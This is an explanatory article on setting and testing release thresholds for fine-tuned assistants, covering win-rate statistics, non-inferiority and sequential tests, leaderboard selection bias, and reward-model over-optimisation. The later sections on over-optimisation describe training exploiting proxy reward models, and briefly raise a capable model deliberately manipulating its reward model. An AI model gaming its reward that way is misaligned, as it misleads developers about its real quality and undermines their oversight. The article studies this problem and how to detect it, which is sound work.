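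A developer can also work from the cost of a bad answer. If a good answer brings a benefit and a bad one a cost, the assistant does more good than harm when

share of good answers > cost of a bad answer / (cost of a bad answer + benefit of a good answer)

Suppose a good answer about a tenancy dispute saves the user 20 minutes and a bad one wastes three hours. For the model to save users time on average, more than 180 / 200, or 90%, of its answers have to be good. If a good birthday poem also saves 20 minutes but a bad one wastes only five, the share only has to exceed 20%. These times are guesses, but the example shows why a single threshold will be too strict for some requests and too lax for others. Commey (2026), in *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, similarly treats numerical thresholds as starting points, which a team should adjust to the risks of its field, its traffic and the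 failures it sees in use.

### What a mean can hide

Suppose 90% of a model's answers score 4.5 out of 5 and the other 10% score 1.5. The mean is 0.9 × 4.5 + 0.1 × 1.5, or 4.2, so the model passes a threshold of 4 even though one answer in ten is bad.

A limit on the share of answers that score below a cut-off prevents a model from passing when too many of its answers are poor. Raising the threshold for the average score doesn't solve this problem. A threshold of 4.3 would reject a model that scored 4.2 on every answer, but accept one that scored 4.5 on 95% of answers and 1.5 on the rest.

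The bad answers may also all belong to one type of request. Commey tested two small open models on extracting data, answering from supplied documents and following instructions, with 30 cases of each. Stricter instructions about the form of the output improved extraction for both models. But when Commey added generic rules to the user's prompt, the number of document cases that Qwen 2.5 passed fell from 26 to nine. The test was small and changed the prompts, not the models, but fine-tuning can also affect some types of request differently from others. A minimum for each type would catch such a fall, provided the developer has listed the right types.

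### A worked test

Suppose the threshold is a 55% win rate over the current model, and a new checkpoint wins 228 of 400 comparisons, or 57%. The standard error measures how much a score typically varies from one sample of prompts to another. For a win rate p over n comparisons it is

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

Here that is √(0.57 × 0.43 / 400), or about 0.025. To show that the true win rate is above 55%, the developer calculates a one-sided 95% lower bound:

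lower bound = p − 1.645 × standard error

This gives a lower bound of 0.57 − 0.041, or about 53%. Because 55% lies between this and the matching upper bound of about 61%, the result doesn't show whether the checkpoint passes or fails. If the developer applied this rule to many models with a true win rate of exactly 55%, about one in twenty would pass by luck.

More comparisons would narrow the range. If the checkpoint kept winning 57% of them, the lower bound would reach 55% after about 1,660 comparisons (1.645² × 0.57 × 0.43 / 0.02²). But if its true win rate is 57%, a test of that size has only an even chance of success, because the checkpoint will score below 57% about half the time.

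Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a sample-size formula that allows for this. In a one-sided version for a win rate, with an 80% chance that a model which deserves to pass does pass, it becomes

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × p × (1 − p) / (p − threshold)²

| True win rate | Comparisons needed for an 80% chance of passing a 55% threshold |
|---|---|
| 57% | about 3,800 |
| 58% | about 1,700 |
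| 60% | about 600 |
| 65% | about 140 |

With only 400 comparisons, the checkpoint would have needed at least 237 wins to pass. If its true win rate was 57%, it had about a one in five chance of passing. The developer could have calculated this before paying any raters, and then either collected more comparisons or waited for a better checkpoint. Ties make the test more expensive. If half the comparisons end in a tie and the developer drops them, 3,800 usable comparisons require 7,600 prompts.

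### Pairing, repeated answers and clusters

A win rate already compares two models on the same prompts. When each answer gets its own mark, the developer can get the same advantage by subtracting one model's mark from the other's on every prompt and averaging the differences. Some prompts are hard for both models, and subtraction removes that shared difficulty:

variance of the difference = variance of A + variance of B − 2 × covariance of A and B

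Suppose both models' marks have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.5 across 400 prompts. The standard error of the difference between their means is 0.05 with pairing and 0.071 without it. A developer would need twice as many prompts to get the same precision without pairing.

Miller uses two fictional models, Galleon and Dreadnought, to illustrate how paired analysis can change a comparison. Dreadnought leads on two of three tests, by 3.1 and 2.7 points, and Galleon leads on the third by 2.5. In a paired analysis, only Galleon's lead is larger than chance would easily explain, partly because that test has far more questions.

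A model may also give a good answer to a prompt on one run and a poor one on the next. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) used more than 100,000 pairs of models to separate this variation from the variation between questions. In paired comparisons, the variation between runs was usually larger, so averaging several answers to each question made small differences much easier to detect. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, a typical pair of models had to differ by 11 points to reach significance without pairing or averaging, and by two to four points with both.

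A computer can check answers to programming problems, but part of the variation in helpfulness scores comes from the raters, so having the model answer each prompt several times will probably help less. Repeated answers also can't make up for having too few prompts. Wang points out that a training curve, which plots the scores of successive checkpoints on the same questions, doesn't show how much the scores depend on those questions.

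Lowering the model's temperature, which controls how randomly it chooses each word, would make its answers more consistent. Miller advises against this just to reduce noise, because the developer would then be testing a model that behaves differently from the one users get.

All these formulas assume that observations are independent, but test data often comes in clusters, such as several prompts from one user or several turns from one conversation. Miller found that on DROP, a test with many questions about each passage of text, the correct standard error was three times the one that ignored the clusters. Suppose the 400 comparisons in the worked test were five turns from each of 80 conversations, and results within a conversation had a correlation of 0.25. The variance would double, because 1 + (5 − 1) × 0.25 = 2. The 400 comparisons would then be equivalent to 200 independent ones, and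 the lower bound would fall from 53% to 51%.

### Moving the threshold for an AI judge

If an AI judge supplies the verdicts, the developer can account for its errors by correcting the score or adjusting the threshold. In *Noisy but Valid*, Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) adjust the threshold by converting a limit on the share of bad answers into the share the judge would flag at that limit. The conversion uses the same relation between true and observed rates as the Rogan–Gladen correction.

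Suppose the developer allows at most 25% bad answers, and the judge flags 90% of bad answers and 10% of good ones. The judge would then flag, on average, 30% of the answers from a model exactly at the limit (0.25 × 0.90 + 0.75 × 0.10 = 0.30). To pass, a model's flagged share must be far enough below 30% that the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

How far below the threshold the estimated share of bad answers must be depends mostly on how well the developer knows the judge's error rates. If the developer knew them exactly, a model could pass with up to about 29% of 10,000 answers flagged, which corresponds to 24% bad answers. If the error rates are instead estimated from 100 human-labelled answers, 25 of them bad, the flagged share must be below about 25% under Feng and colleagues' formula, which corresponds to 19% bad answers. A developer who used the 100 human labels alone would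 need to find fewer than about 18% bad answers, so adding the judge's 10,000 verdicts barely helps.

### No worse than the current model

In a non-inferiority test, the developer subtracts the current model's score from the new model's and checks that the lower confidence bound on the difference is above the negative of the margin. With win rates, equal models score 50%, so a margin of three points requires a lower bound above 47%. The checkpoint that won 57% of 400 comparisons passes easily. Its results are good evidence that it is better than the current model, even though they couldn't show a 55% win rate. A new model exactly as good as the current one would need about 1,700 comparisons for an 80% chance of passing.

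A rule that releases a model unless the data shows that it is worse can easily let a worse model through. *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (Zhang, Wu and Qian, 2026) gives a calculation in which a new model is worse by 0.20, the margin is 0.05 and the standard error is 0.10. This rule releases the model 56% of the time, while a proper non-inferiority test releases it less than 0.1% of the time. The rule also gets easier to pass as the test gets noisier, so a developer can raise a model's chance of release by collecting less data.

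Zhang and colleagues then simulated a test with 32 types of request and 512 examples of each. The new model was better on 31 types, but on one it was worse by slightly more than the margin allowed. The rule based on detecting harm released the model in 99.7% of trials, because it required stronger evidence of harm on each type to avoid false alarms across all 32. This made real harm harder to detect. The non-inferiority test released the model in 2.6% of trials. It needed no such adjustment, because a bad model must pass on every type to be released, including the one where it is worse.

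Even good models often fail when they must meet a minimum on every type. Suppose a model truly wins 57% of comparisons on each of ten types, and the developer requires a lower bound above 45% on all of them. With 100 comparisons per type, the model has about a 76% chance of passing on any one type, but only about a 6% chance of passing on all ten. With 400 per type, its chance of passing on all ten is 99%. Zhang and colleagues had this problem when they trained small networks to recognise handwritten digits. They had only 35 to 37 test examples of each digit, and no new network passed in any of their runs, even when further training had raised average accuracy. Their evidence comes only from simulations and these small networks, so it doesn't show how much data a language model would need in practice.

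### Choosing the margin

The margin should reflect what users would notice or mind. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) defines it as the largest difference that doesn't matter in practice and requires the developer to set it before seeing the data. The paper uses a margin of two points of accuracy, but recommends a smaller one when a wrong action is much worse than having someone review the action.

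*Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators* (2026), a study of image models, uses earlier results to set its margin at half the gain that an established method had achieved or two standard errors of the original model's score, whichever is larger. The first part is reasonable for helpfulness. If the current model improved on its predecessor by six points, a margin of three ensures that its replacement keeps at least half of that gain. The second part prevents an unworkably small margin, but it also permits a larger loss when the test is noisier.

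Small permitted losses can add up. If a developer accepts a loss of up to two points at each of five releases, the last model could score ten points below the original without any release failing its test. Zhang and colleagues suggest comparing every release with a fixed reference model, or setting a limit on the total loss.

### Testing again and again

Fine-tuning produces a series of checkpoints, and a developer will want to test each one as it appears. If ten checkpoints each have a true win rate of exactly 55%, and each takes an independent test with a 5% chance of a false pass, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. This chance is lower if the checkpoints' true win rates are below 55%, or if they share test prompts and so tend to pass or fail together.

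Zhang and colleagues simulated a more extreme search, with 100 candidates that were all slightly worse than the margin allowed. When any candidate that passed the test could be released, at least one was wrongly approved in 97.5% of trials.

One remedy is to divide the allowed 5% chance of a false pass by the number of tests. In their simulation, this cut false releases to 3.0%. With ten checkpoints, each test would allow a 0.5% chance, and a checkpoint that won 57% of its comparisons would need about 4,070 comparisons, instead of 1,660, to clear 55%.

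Keeping two sets of prompts is usually more efficient. The developer compares checkpoints on the first set as often as necessary, picks one, and tests it once on the second set, which played no part in training or selection. That one test can then use the full 5%. If the checkpoint fails, the developer can't adjust it and retest it on the same prompts, because those prompts have now influenced the model. A new attempt needs new prompts, or a plan made in advance that allows for several attempts.

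A developer who accepts every apparent improvement can also make performance worse. *TAME* (2026) reports an experiment in which a program repeatedly edited a model's prompt and kept any edit that seemed to help on a small sample. It kept about 12 edits per run, and 45% of them brought no gain on separate test data. In seven of ten runs, the prompt at some point scored more than 0.02 below an earlier version. When an edit had to improve the score by at least one standard error, the program kept a third as many edits, finished with almost the same total gain and never had a drop that large. Requiring two standard errors was too strict, and in two runs the program accepted no edits. The experiment was a stress test, with small samples and a prompt that was already good.

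### Stopping a test early

Checking results while they are still coming in causes a similar problem. If a developer runs an ordinary test at the 5% level ten times on a growing set of comparisons, stopping at the first significant result, they will falsely find a difference between two equal models about 19% of the time.

Sequential tests allow for these checks. Arviv and colleagues use a method from clinical trials, in which the developer decides in advance how many times to look and applies the same stricter cut-off each time. The developer can stop once the model is clearly above or below the threshold, or has become unlikely to reach it. They tried this on results from 206 models that handle both images and text, and stopping when the margin of error reached 2.5 points saved 80% of the cost of the full test.

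Newer methods let the developer check the results after every comparison. They work like a series of bets. For a threshold of 55%, the developer starts an imaginary account with 1 unit and bets that the true win rate is higher, say 57%. Each win multiplies the account by 0.57 / 0.55 and each loss by 0.43 / 0.45. If the true rate is 55% or less, the account doesn't grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. The developer can therefore declare a pass as soon as the account reaches 20.

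After the worked test's 228 wins and 172 losses, the account would hold about 1.4. Reaching 20 will take roughly 3,700 comparisons if the true win rate is 57%, but only about 920 if it is 60%, so the developer can stop sooner.

Kuang and Xia (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Model Evaluation with Selective Queries*, use betting to test another relative threshold, whether a new checkpoint belongs among the best few of a group of models. They bet on differences between models' scores on the same question, so a question that is equally hard for all the models has no effect. With groups of 15 models on six public benchmarks, their method needed 35% to 54% fewer questions than an earlier method with the same guarantee. If the checkpoint is exactly level with the cut-off, the test may never finish.

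Sequential tests shorten an evaluation most when a model is clearly above or below the threshold. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), a survey of ways to shorten evaluations, warns that distinguishing two models with similar performance may take almost the whole benchmark. Successive checkpoints often perform similarly. A sequential test also limits the risk of a false pass only for the checkpoint it was run on, so a developer who tests ten checkpoints still has to allow for ten chances of a false pass.

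### The best of several scores

Choosing the checkpoint with the highest score biases that score upward, even if nobody tests for significance. Suppose ten checkpoints all have a true win rate of 55%, and each gets its own 400 comparisons. The highest of the ten scores will be almost 59% on average. The checkpoint with that score was only the luckiest, so it will probably score about 55% on fresh prompts.

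*The Leaderboard Illusion* examined this bias on the public arena. Several of its researchers were from Cohere, which had models on the leaderboard. The team found 27 private versions of Meta's models on the site leading up to Llama 4's release. They proved that the best of several noisy scores is, on average, higher than a typical one. They also submitted the same small model twice under different names. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them.

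The size of the advantage is less clear. The paper's summary says that testing ten versions raises the best score by about 100 points, while its main text gives about 50 points for 20 versions. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* puts the effect at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each. It also notes that the two copies' margins of error, each roughly 20 points, overlapped.

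Much of this disagreement comes from mixing real improvement with luck. *Feedback on Figure 7*, the operators' technical note, points out that a company which tests several versions may find one that really is better, and a benchmark ought to help it do so. Only the part of the score due to luck is bias. The operators' figure is plausible for that part, since a score based on 3,000 votes has a standard error of about six points, and the luckiest of 50 identical models would score about 14 points too high.

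The two copies' scores also fit this account. Scores with such wide margins of error differ by about 12 points on average by chance alone, so a gap of 17 is unremarkable. But it was enough to move a model past four competitors, and a company that could publish only the higher score would have gained those places without improving its model.

The two sides also propose different remedies. *The Leaderboard Illusion* recommends barring companies from withdrawing scores and limiting how many private versions each can test. LMArena relies on fresh votes, which it says soon remove the bias. Under its 2025 *Leaderboard Policy*, if a company had tested more than ten versions in parallel, the score stayed provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in after release. By April 2026, Arena was marking the score of any model tested before release as preliminary until it had enough new votes, though the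 policy gives no number. A developer can apply the same rule privately by reporting only the score from the final, untouched set of prompts.

### How Meta chose among versions of Llama 2

*Llama 2* (2023) describes these choices in unusual detail. Meta's team trained five successive versions of its chat model with RLHF. To choose among candidates in each round, they first scored them with their latest reward model, which was quick and cheap, and saved human evaluation for major versions. To check the reward model, they also scored answers with a second one trained on more general public data, and saw no sign that the two were diverging. Within a round, they used held-out prompts to decide when to stop training.

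They also collected answers from both the new and previous versions for the next batch of human comparisons. This showed whether the new version was worse, at no extra cost and on new prompts each time.

For the human evaluation, three raters judged each of about 4,000 prompts on a seven-point scale. Against the version of ChatGPT then available, the largest Llama 2 model won 36% of comparisons, tied 31.5% and lost 32.5%. If ties count as half a win, its win rate was 51.8%. With each prompt treated as one observation, the one-sided bounds on that rate are about 50.7% and 52.8%, so Llama 2 would have passed a threshold of parity with ChatGPT and clearly failed one of 55%. When GPT-4 was the judge and the prompts were a different, smaller set, the final version won more than 60%. A developer with a 55% threshold might therefore have reached opposite conclusions from the two evaluations.

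Agreement between raters, corrected for chance as kappa is, ranged from 0.37 to 0.55. It was at the lower end when the models were closely matched, as in the comparison with ChatGPT. The prompts included no coding or reasoning tasks, and the researchers cautioned that other prompts or instructions could have given different results.

Overall scores also did not show at least one decline in ability. The third version was better on average but worse at writing rhyming poems, which the team noticed by reading its answers. They had trained it only on answers from the version just before it. For later versions they added the best answers from all earlier rounds, and they report, without giving figures, that this fixed the problem.

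In its account of these choices, Meta doesn't mention a score that any version had to reach. The team compared each version with its predecessor and with competitors, and concluded that the last version was about level with ChatGPT. Meta may have had a target that it didn't publish. Readers can see that the model improved from round to round, but without a published target they can't tell why the fifth version was good enough to release and the fourth was not.

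## How training against the measure distorts it

Meta's team scored Llama 2's answers with a second reward model to guard against over-optimisation, in which training keeps raising the reward while the answers get worse. Lambert describes how the true objective starts to "get better, then get worse" as training optimises a proxy for it. This differs from overfitting, in which a model memorises its training data and does badly on anything new. An over-optimised model can still earn high rewards on new prompts, so measuring the reward on them doesn't expose the problem.

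Stock phrases such as "Certainly!", which Lambert lists among the symptoms, are a mild example. A rater may like an answer that opens this way, and the reward model learns to score such answers well. But the reward model scores each answer separately, so the average reward doesn't fall when every answer opens the same way.

### A reward model in place of people

Tracing this rise and fall with human ratings would be expensive, because the differences are small and each point on the curve needs many comparisons. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced people with a "gold" model, InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model, and treated its scores as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, marking the higher-scoring answer in each pair as preferred. On these labels they trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with between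 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and tracked the gold score, which they could compute as often as they liked.

They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning with PPO. The other was best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n answers to a prompt and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. Best-of-n changes no parameters, but it does change which answers come out, and the KL divergence from the original model has an exact formula (with natural logarithms, as throughout this section):

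KL divergence = log n − (n − 1) / n

Picking the best of 16 answers gives a divergence of about 1.8, and picking the best of 1,000 gives about 5.9. With both methods, the gold score rose and then fell as optimisation continued.

### The curves and their peaks

Gao and colleagues described the gold score in terms of d, the square root of the KL divergence. For small changes to a model, KL divergence grows with the square of the change, so d behaves roughly like an ordinary distance from the starting point. The curves that fitted best were

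best of n: gold score = d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (a − b × log d)

The starting model scores 0. The constant a reflects how much optimisation improves the answers at first, and b reflects how quickly the proxy's errors reduce that improvement. Both values differ between methods and depend on the size of the proxy and the amount of data used to train it.

The curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best of n, the slope is a − 2bd, so the peak is at d = a / (2b). For reinforcement learning, the slope is a − b × log d − b, so the peak is at d = exp(a/b − 1).

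If a = 1 and b = 0.1, the gold score under best of n peaks at d = 5, where it is 5 × (1 − 0.5) = 2.5, and returns to 0 at d = 10. But d = 5 means a KL divergence of 25, which would take about 200 billion answers per prompt to reach. A developer with such a good proxy would run out of computing power long before the peak. If b is 0.25 instead, the peak comes at d = 2, which takes only about 150 answers per prompt.

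Reinforcement learning can move a model much further, and the location of its peak is very sensitive to b. With a = 1, the peak is at a KL divergence of about 20 when b = 0.4 and about 106 when b = 0.3. A developer who copies a KL limit from someone else's training run could therefore stop far too early or far too late.

The researchers chose the best-of-n curve using data on up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and the curve then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. The reinforcement learning curve probably doesn't hold for very small amounts of training, because its slope is infinite at d = 0.

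These curves explain why reaching a target on the reward model doesn't show that a model is helpful. Suppose that a = 1 and b = 0.4 for reinforcement learning, and that the proxy's own score rises steadily at 1.2 per unit of d. (Gao and colleagues found that proxy scores eventually rise roughly in a straight line, though they couldn't fit them well.)

| d | KL divergence | Proxy score | Gold score |
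|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.2 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 4 | 2.4 | 1.45 |
| 4.5 | 20 | 5.4 | 1.79 |
| 7.5 | 56 | 9.0 | 1.46 |
| 12 | 144 | 14.4 | 0.07 |

A developer who required a proxy score of 9 would get a model about as good as the one that scored 2.4 and worse than the one that scored 5.4. At a proxy score of 14.4, almost all the improvement is gone, and the proxy scores alone don't show where quality peaked.

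### Why the two scores separate

Part of the gap comes from noise. If the proxy's score is the true score plus random error, selecting high-scoring answers also selects answers with lucky errors. When both are normally distributed and independent, the expected gains are related by

true gain = proxy gain × variance of true score / (variance of true score + variance of error)

If the error has a quarter of the variance of the true score, 80% of the apparent gain is real. Noise of this kind exaggerates progress, but the true score still rises whenever the proxy score does, so the noise can't explain why answers get worse.

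Gao and colleagues think the decline comes mainly from answers unlike any in the proxy's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy may reward length without limit, and training will then push the model past the point where extra length helps. The researchers had seen this in other InstructGPT experiments, where optimised models wrote very long answers even when a short one would have been preferable. Even within the range of its data, a proxy may reward length if informative answers tend to be long, although padding an answer doesn't make it more informative.

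A capable enough model might also manipulate its reward model deliberately. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to do this and warned that their curves might not hold for stronger ones. They used GPT-3, so the warning applies to anyone using the curves for a model from 2026.

Their experiment also leaves out errors in human judgement, because the gold score is correct by definition. In real training, the labels come from raters who may overvalue confidence or length, and a reward model that reproduced their labels perfectly would still reward the wrong things. A later section describes OpenAI's 2025 update to GPT-4o, a case in which users' approval was itself a misleading signal.

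### What moves the peak

Larger proxies had a smaller b, so training could go further before the answers got worse. More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons improved the gold score substantially, but training on the same comparisons four times instead of once didn't improve it.

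A language model with 6 billion parameters started out better than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from training, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. A comparison of only two sizes is weak evidence about much larger models.

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the usual KL penalty slowed the model's drift but didn't improve the gold score at any given divergence, so it had the same effect as stopping earlier. It also widened the gap between the proxy and gold scores. Bai and colleagues used a coefficient of 0.001, which subtracts only 0.1 from the reward at a divergence of 100, and thought the penalty might be unnecessary.

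Coste et al. (2024), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, got a better result by combining a small penalty with several reward models. They optimised conservatively, for example by using the lowest score from any of the models. An answer that exploits one model's error then gets a low score unless the others make the same error. In their PPO experiments, this always reduced over-optimisation, and adding the small penalty prevented it without lowering performance. The two results are compatible, since Gao and colleagues trained against one reward model at a time and cautioned that their finding might depend on the training settings. A developer with a single reward model shouldn't rely on the penalty alone.

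### The split test

Bai and colleagues tested for over-optimisation without using a gold model. They split their crowdworkers' comparisons in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. They used one to supply the reward during reinforcement learning and the other only to score the results. If the first reward model has learned a chance quirk of its half of the data, the second probably hasn't, so a gap between their scores suggests that training is exploiting such quirks.

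The reward model used in training and a second one not used in training gave closely matching scores until about 150,000 training samples into reinforcement learning. After that, the one used in training gave higher scores. When the test was repeated with models of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, larger reward models were harder to exploit.

The test needs no new human labels, so it suits a developer who can't afford regular human evaluation. But each reward model gets only half the data, and Gao and colleagues' results suggest that this makes both easier to exploit. A gap between the scores is good evidence that the model is exploiting a reward model, but similar scores are much weaker evidence that it isn't. Both halves of the data came from the same crowdworkers, who often preferred answers with broken web links, so both reward models could learn to score such answers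 highly, and the scores would still agree as the model produced more broken links. Bai and colleagues call the test inconclusive for this reason. Meta's check was probably stronger, because its second reward model learned from more general public data.

A more rigorous test is to save the model at several points during training and have people compare the saved versions. When Bai and colleagues did this, the crowdworkers' ratings improved a lot, but less than the reward model had predicted.

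### How much training the data can support

Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for how the peak depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, a paper from September 2026, propose one. With M comparisons and a limit of K on the KL divergence, they find that the achievable gain grows roughly as

√(the smaller of log M and K)

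Their argument treats fine-tuning as picking the best from a pile of answers. Suppose the answers' true scores follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The best of n answers is then, on average, about σ × √(2 log n) above the mean. A KL limit of K allows roughly as much selection as picking the best of exp(K) answers, so it caps the gain at σ × √(2K). The data sets a separate cap. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, and the developer knows nothing about the rest. If only a fraction p of answers is relevant to any given prompt, the two caps together give

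gain ≤ σ × √(2 × the smaller of K and log(1 + 2pM))

Suppose a developer has 100,000 comparisons and p is 0.01. The logarithm is then 7.6. With K = 5, the gain can't exceed 3.2σ, and raising K to 7.6 lifts the cap to 3.9σ. Raising K further to 20 leaves the cap unchanged and gives training more room to exploit the reward model's errors. Ten times as much data would raise the cap by only 14%, to about 4.4σ.

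The researchers therefore advise setting K close to log(pM), which is 6.9 in this example. A lower limit leaves some of the information in the data unused, and a higher one risks over-optimisation. Developers will find it hard to choose a first value of K this way, because they have no obvious way to measure p, which is a simplified representation of how far comparisons on some prompts carry over to others. The advice is more useful for adjusting a limit that already works. A developer with ten times as many comparisons can raise K by log 10, or about 2.3, whatever p is.

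Aouad and colleagues tested the law by repeating the gold-and-proxy experiment with newer models. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters, and their proxies had 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They took 1,000 prompts from Arena, had a small Qwen model write 600 answers to each, and paired the answers into as many as 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they found the highest gold score that best-of-n sampling reached on 128 new prompts, with up to 8,192 answers per prompt.

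The results fitted the predicted shape well. Across ten dataset sizes, from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the smallest proxy's peak gain, compared with 80% for √M and 57% for M. Plain log M explained 99.0%, too close to distinguish from √(log M), though √(log M) fitted significantly better for the two larger proxies. Under either formula, each further improvement takes many times more data than the last.

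The law also held when the researchers added noise that changed 33.6% of the labels, which is probably more noise than most human raters would introduce, although the fit fell to between 95% and 96%. It also held when they replaced best-of-n with an idealised version of reinforcement learning that gives high-scoring answers more weight.

Every prompt in the experiment contributed 300 comparisons, so larger datasets also covered more prompts, from two in the smallest to 1,000 in the largest. The gains may have come as much from more varied prompts as from more comparisons, and a developer who collects more comparisons on the same prompts might see less benefit. The experiments also tested how the peak grows with M, but not whether log(pM) is the right value for K.

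Aouad and colleagues leave tests with human preferences and with training of the language model to future work. The training tests matter a great deal for K because Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement. A limit of 7 could therefore be sensible for best-of-n but much too strict for PPO.

### Refreshing the reward model

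If a reward model fails on answers unlike its training data, an obvious remedy is to retrain it on comparisons of newer answers. Bai and colleagues did this roughly every week, adding each batch of comparisons to the earlier data and then training new reward models and assistants.

They also checked that the benefit came from fresh data, not just more data. Two training runs each used about 44,000 comparisons. One run used only comparisons from the original dataset. The other drew a third from that dataset, a third from best-of-n answers, and a third from models already trained with reinforcement learning. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second run's model.

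Refreshing gets harder as the answers improve. The team's final reward model correctly predicted crowdworkers' choices for 74% of pairs from the original dataset, 70% of pairs that included best-of-n answers, and 67% of pairs from the latest models. It was therefore least accurate on the answers that matter most when a developer is deciding whether to stop.

Gao and colleagues calculated that, if their curve holds, splitting training over a total distance d into k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each, should raise the gold score by b × d × log k compared with a single round. In the earlier example, with b = 0.4 and training that stops at the peak, four rounds instead of one would raise the score from 1.8 to 4.3. This assumes that a and b stay the same in every round and that the distances covered in each round add up to d.

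Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tried this in practice and got more modest results. They used a gold model with 7 billion parameters, a language model with 410 million, and proxies with 70 or 160 million. In each of four rounds, the current language model answered 1,000 instructions, the gold model labelled the answers, and the researchers trained a new proxy and ran 6,000 steps of PPO against it.

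The gap between proxy and gold scores narrowed with each round. In the first round, the gold score collapsed once the KL divergence passed about 200, and fell below zero. By the fourth round, it stayed positive even at high divergences. But the gains levelled off after three rounds for most versions of the method, and some over-optimisation remained after four rounds in every version.

Pooling the comparisons from every round worked best. Part of the advantage came from having more data, since the pool was four times as large in the fourth round as in the first. But the versions that kept the amount of data constant also did much better in the fourth round than in the first, so fresh answers helped even without more data.

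The results also depended on where each round of training started. Restarting from the original fine-tuned model every time was the most reliable. Continuing from the previous round's model, as Gao and colleagues' formula assumes, went badly because each round ran long enough to damage the model, and better reward models couldn't repair the damage. In the third and fourth rounds, the average gold score of these models never rose above zero. Starting from a mixture of the old and new parameters worked better, but didn't fix the most badly over-optimised runs. A developer who refreshes the reward model should therefore keep the original model and be ready to discard the latest one.

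These models are tiny by current standards and no people took part, so the number of useful rounds could easily differ for a commercial assistant. Wolf and colleagues found that larger reward models made some of the weaker methods more competitive.

### Four ways to decide when to stop

The simplest stopping rule is to train for a fixed number of steps, regardless of how the model behaves. Without a penalty, KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of steps, so d grows roughly in proportion to the steps. In the example that peaks at d = 4.5, training for twice the ideal number of steps would take the model to d = 9, where the gold score is 1.09 instead of 1.79, a loss of about 40% of the improvement.

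A divergence budget stops training at a chosen KL divergence. KL divergence at least measures how much the model has changed, and Gao and colleagues found that the peak stayed in nearly the same place for both of their language models. But a budget set for one training method doesn't suit another. KL divergence can also grow through changes unrelated to quality, while a small change in the wrong place can alter a model's behaviour a lot.

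In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found that stopping when the training loss flattens works badly for models trained on preferences. Many developers use this rule, and it works well in ordinary supervised learning. The study covered direct preference optimisation (DPO) and two similar methods, which train a language model directly on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The models had 1 to 6.9 billion parameters and summarised Reddit posts, and GPT-4 judged the summaries.

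Training without a reward model didn't prevent over-optimisation. Win rates rose and fell along much the same curve that Gao and colleagues had fitted for reinforcement learning. When the limit on divergence was loose, most runs peaked after only a quarter of the training data. The win rate had little relation to the loss or to the model's accuracy at telling the preferred answer from the other. Correcting for length didn't solve the problem, so the models must have been exploiting other features too.

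*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) reports DPO runs in which a higher loss on evaluation data accompanied a better win rate, so stopping at the lowest loss would have selected a worse checkpoint. The paper argues that stopping early is not an option, because nobody can monitor the win rate during training. That claim is too strong, because Bai and colleagues' crowdworkers compared saved versions of a model, and an AI judge could do so more cheaply, if less accurately.

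The remaining option is to stop training when an independent evaluation gets worse. *EvalStop* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, June 2026) introduces such a rule for cloud platforms where many customers share computer chips. The system tests each model at regular intervals. If the score falls twice in a row, it ends the training run, keeps the best checkpoint and frees the chips for someone else.

The researchers tested the rule only in a simulation, with no real language models. Each of its five repetitions had 200 fine-tuning jobs, about 80% of which used RLHF. In 60% of the RLHF jobs, the simulated quality peaked between 55% and 75% of the way through training and then fell. In the others, it kept rising to the end. The stopping rules could use test scores or losses, but not the kind of job.

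| Stopping rule | Over-optimising runs it stopped | Stops that were correct (precision) | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| At 65% of planned training | 100% | 57.1% | 64.5% |
| When the loss flattens | 38.3% | 57.0% | 24.7% |
| After two consecutive declines (EvalStop) | 99.3% | 98.3% | 1.5% |

The loss did badly because, in the simulation, it flattened at about the same time in healthy and over-optimising runs. The fixed rule did badly because it stopped every RLHF job. The paper describes the last column as the share of healthy RLHF jobs that each rule stopped, but that share would be 100% for the fixed rule. The published figures would make sense if the column also counted healthy jobs that used other kinds of fine-tuning. In that case, EvalStop still stopped only about 2.3% of healthy RLHF jobs.

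EvalStop depends on accurate test scores. When noise in the scores had a standard deviation of 0.05, its precision was 91% and it caught 89% of over-optimising runs. At 0.12, these figures fell to 81% and 70%. For a win rate near 50%, those noise levels correspond to about 100 and 17 comparisons per checkpoint. Testing after every 5% of training saved 24% of the planned computing time, while testing after every 30% saved less than 1%.

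Two declines worked best partly because of the simulation's design. Tests came after every 15% of training, and the peak came more than halfway through. That rarely left time for four declines, so a rule that required four almost never stopped training.

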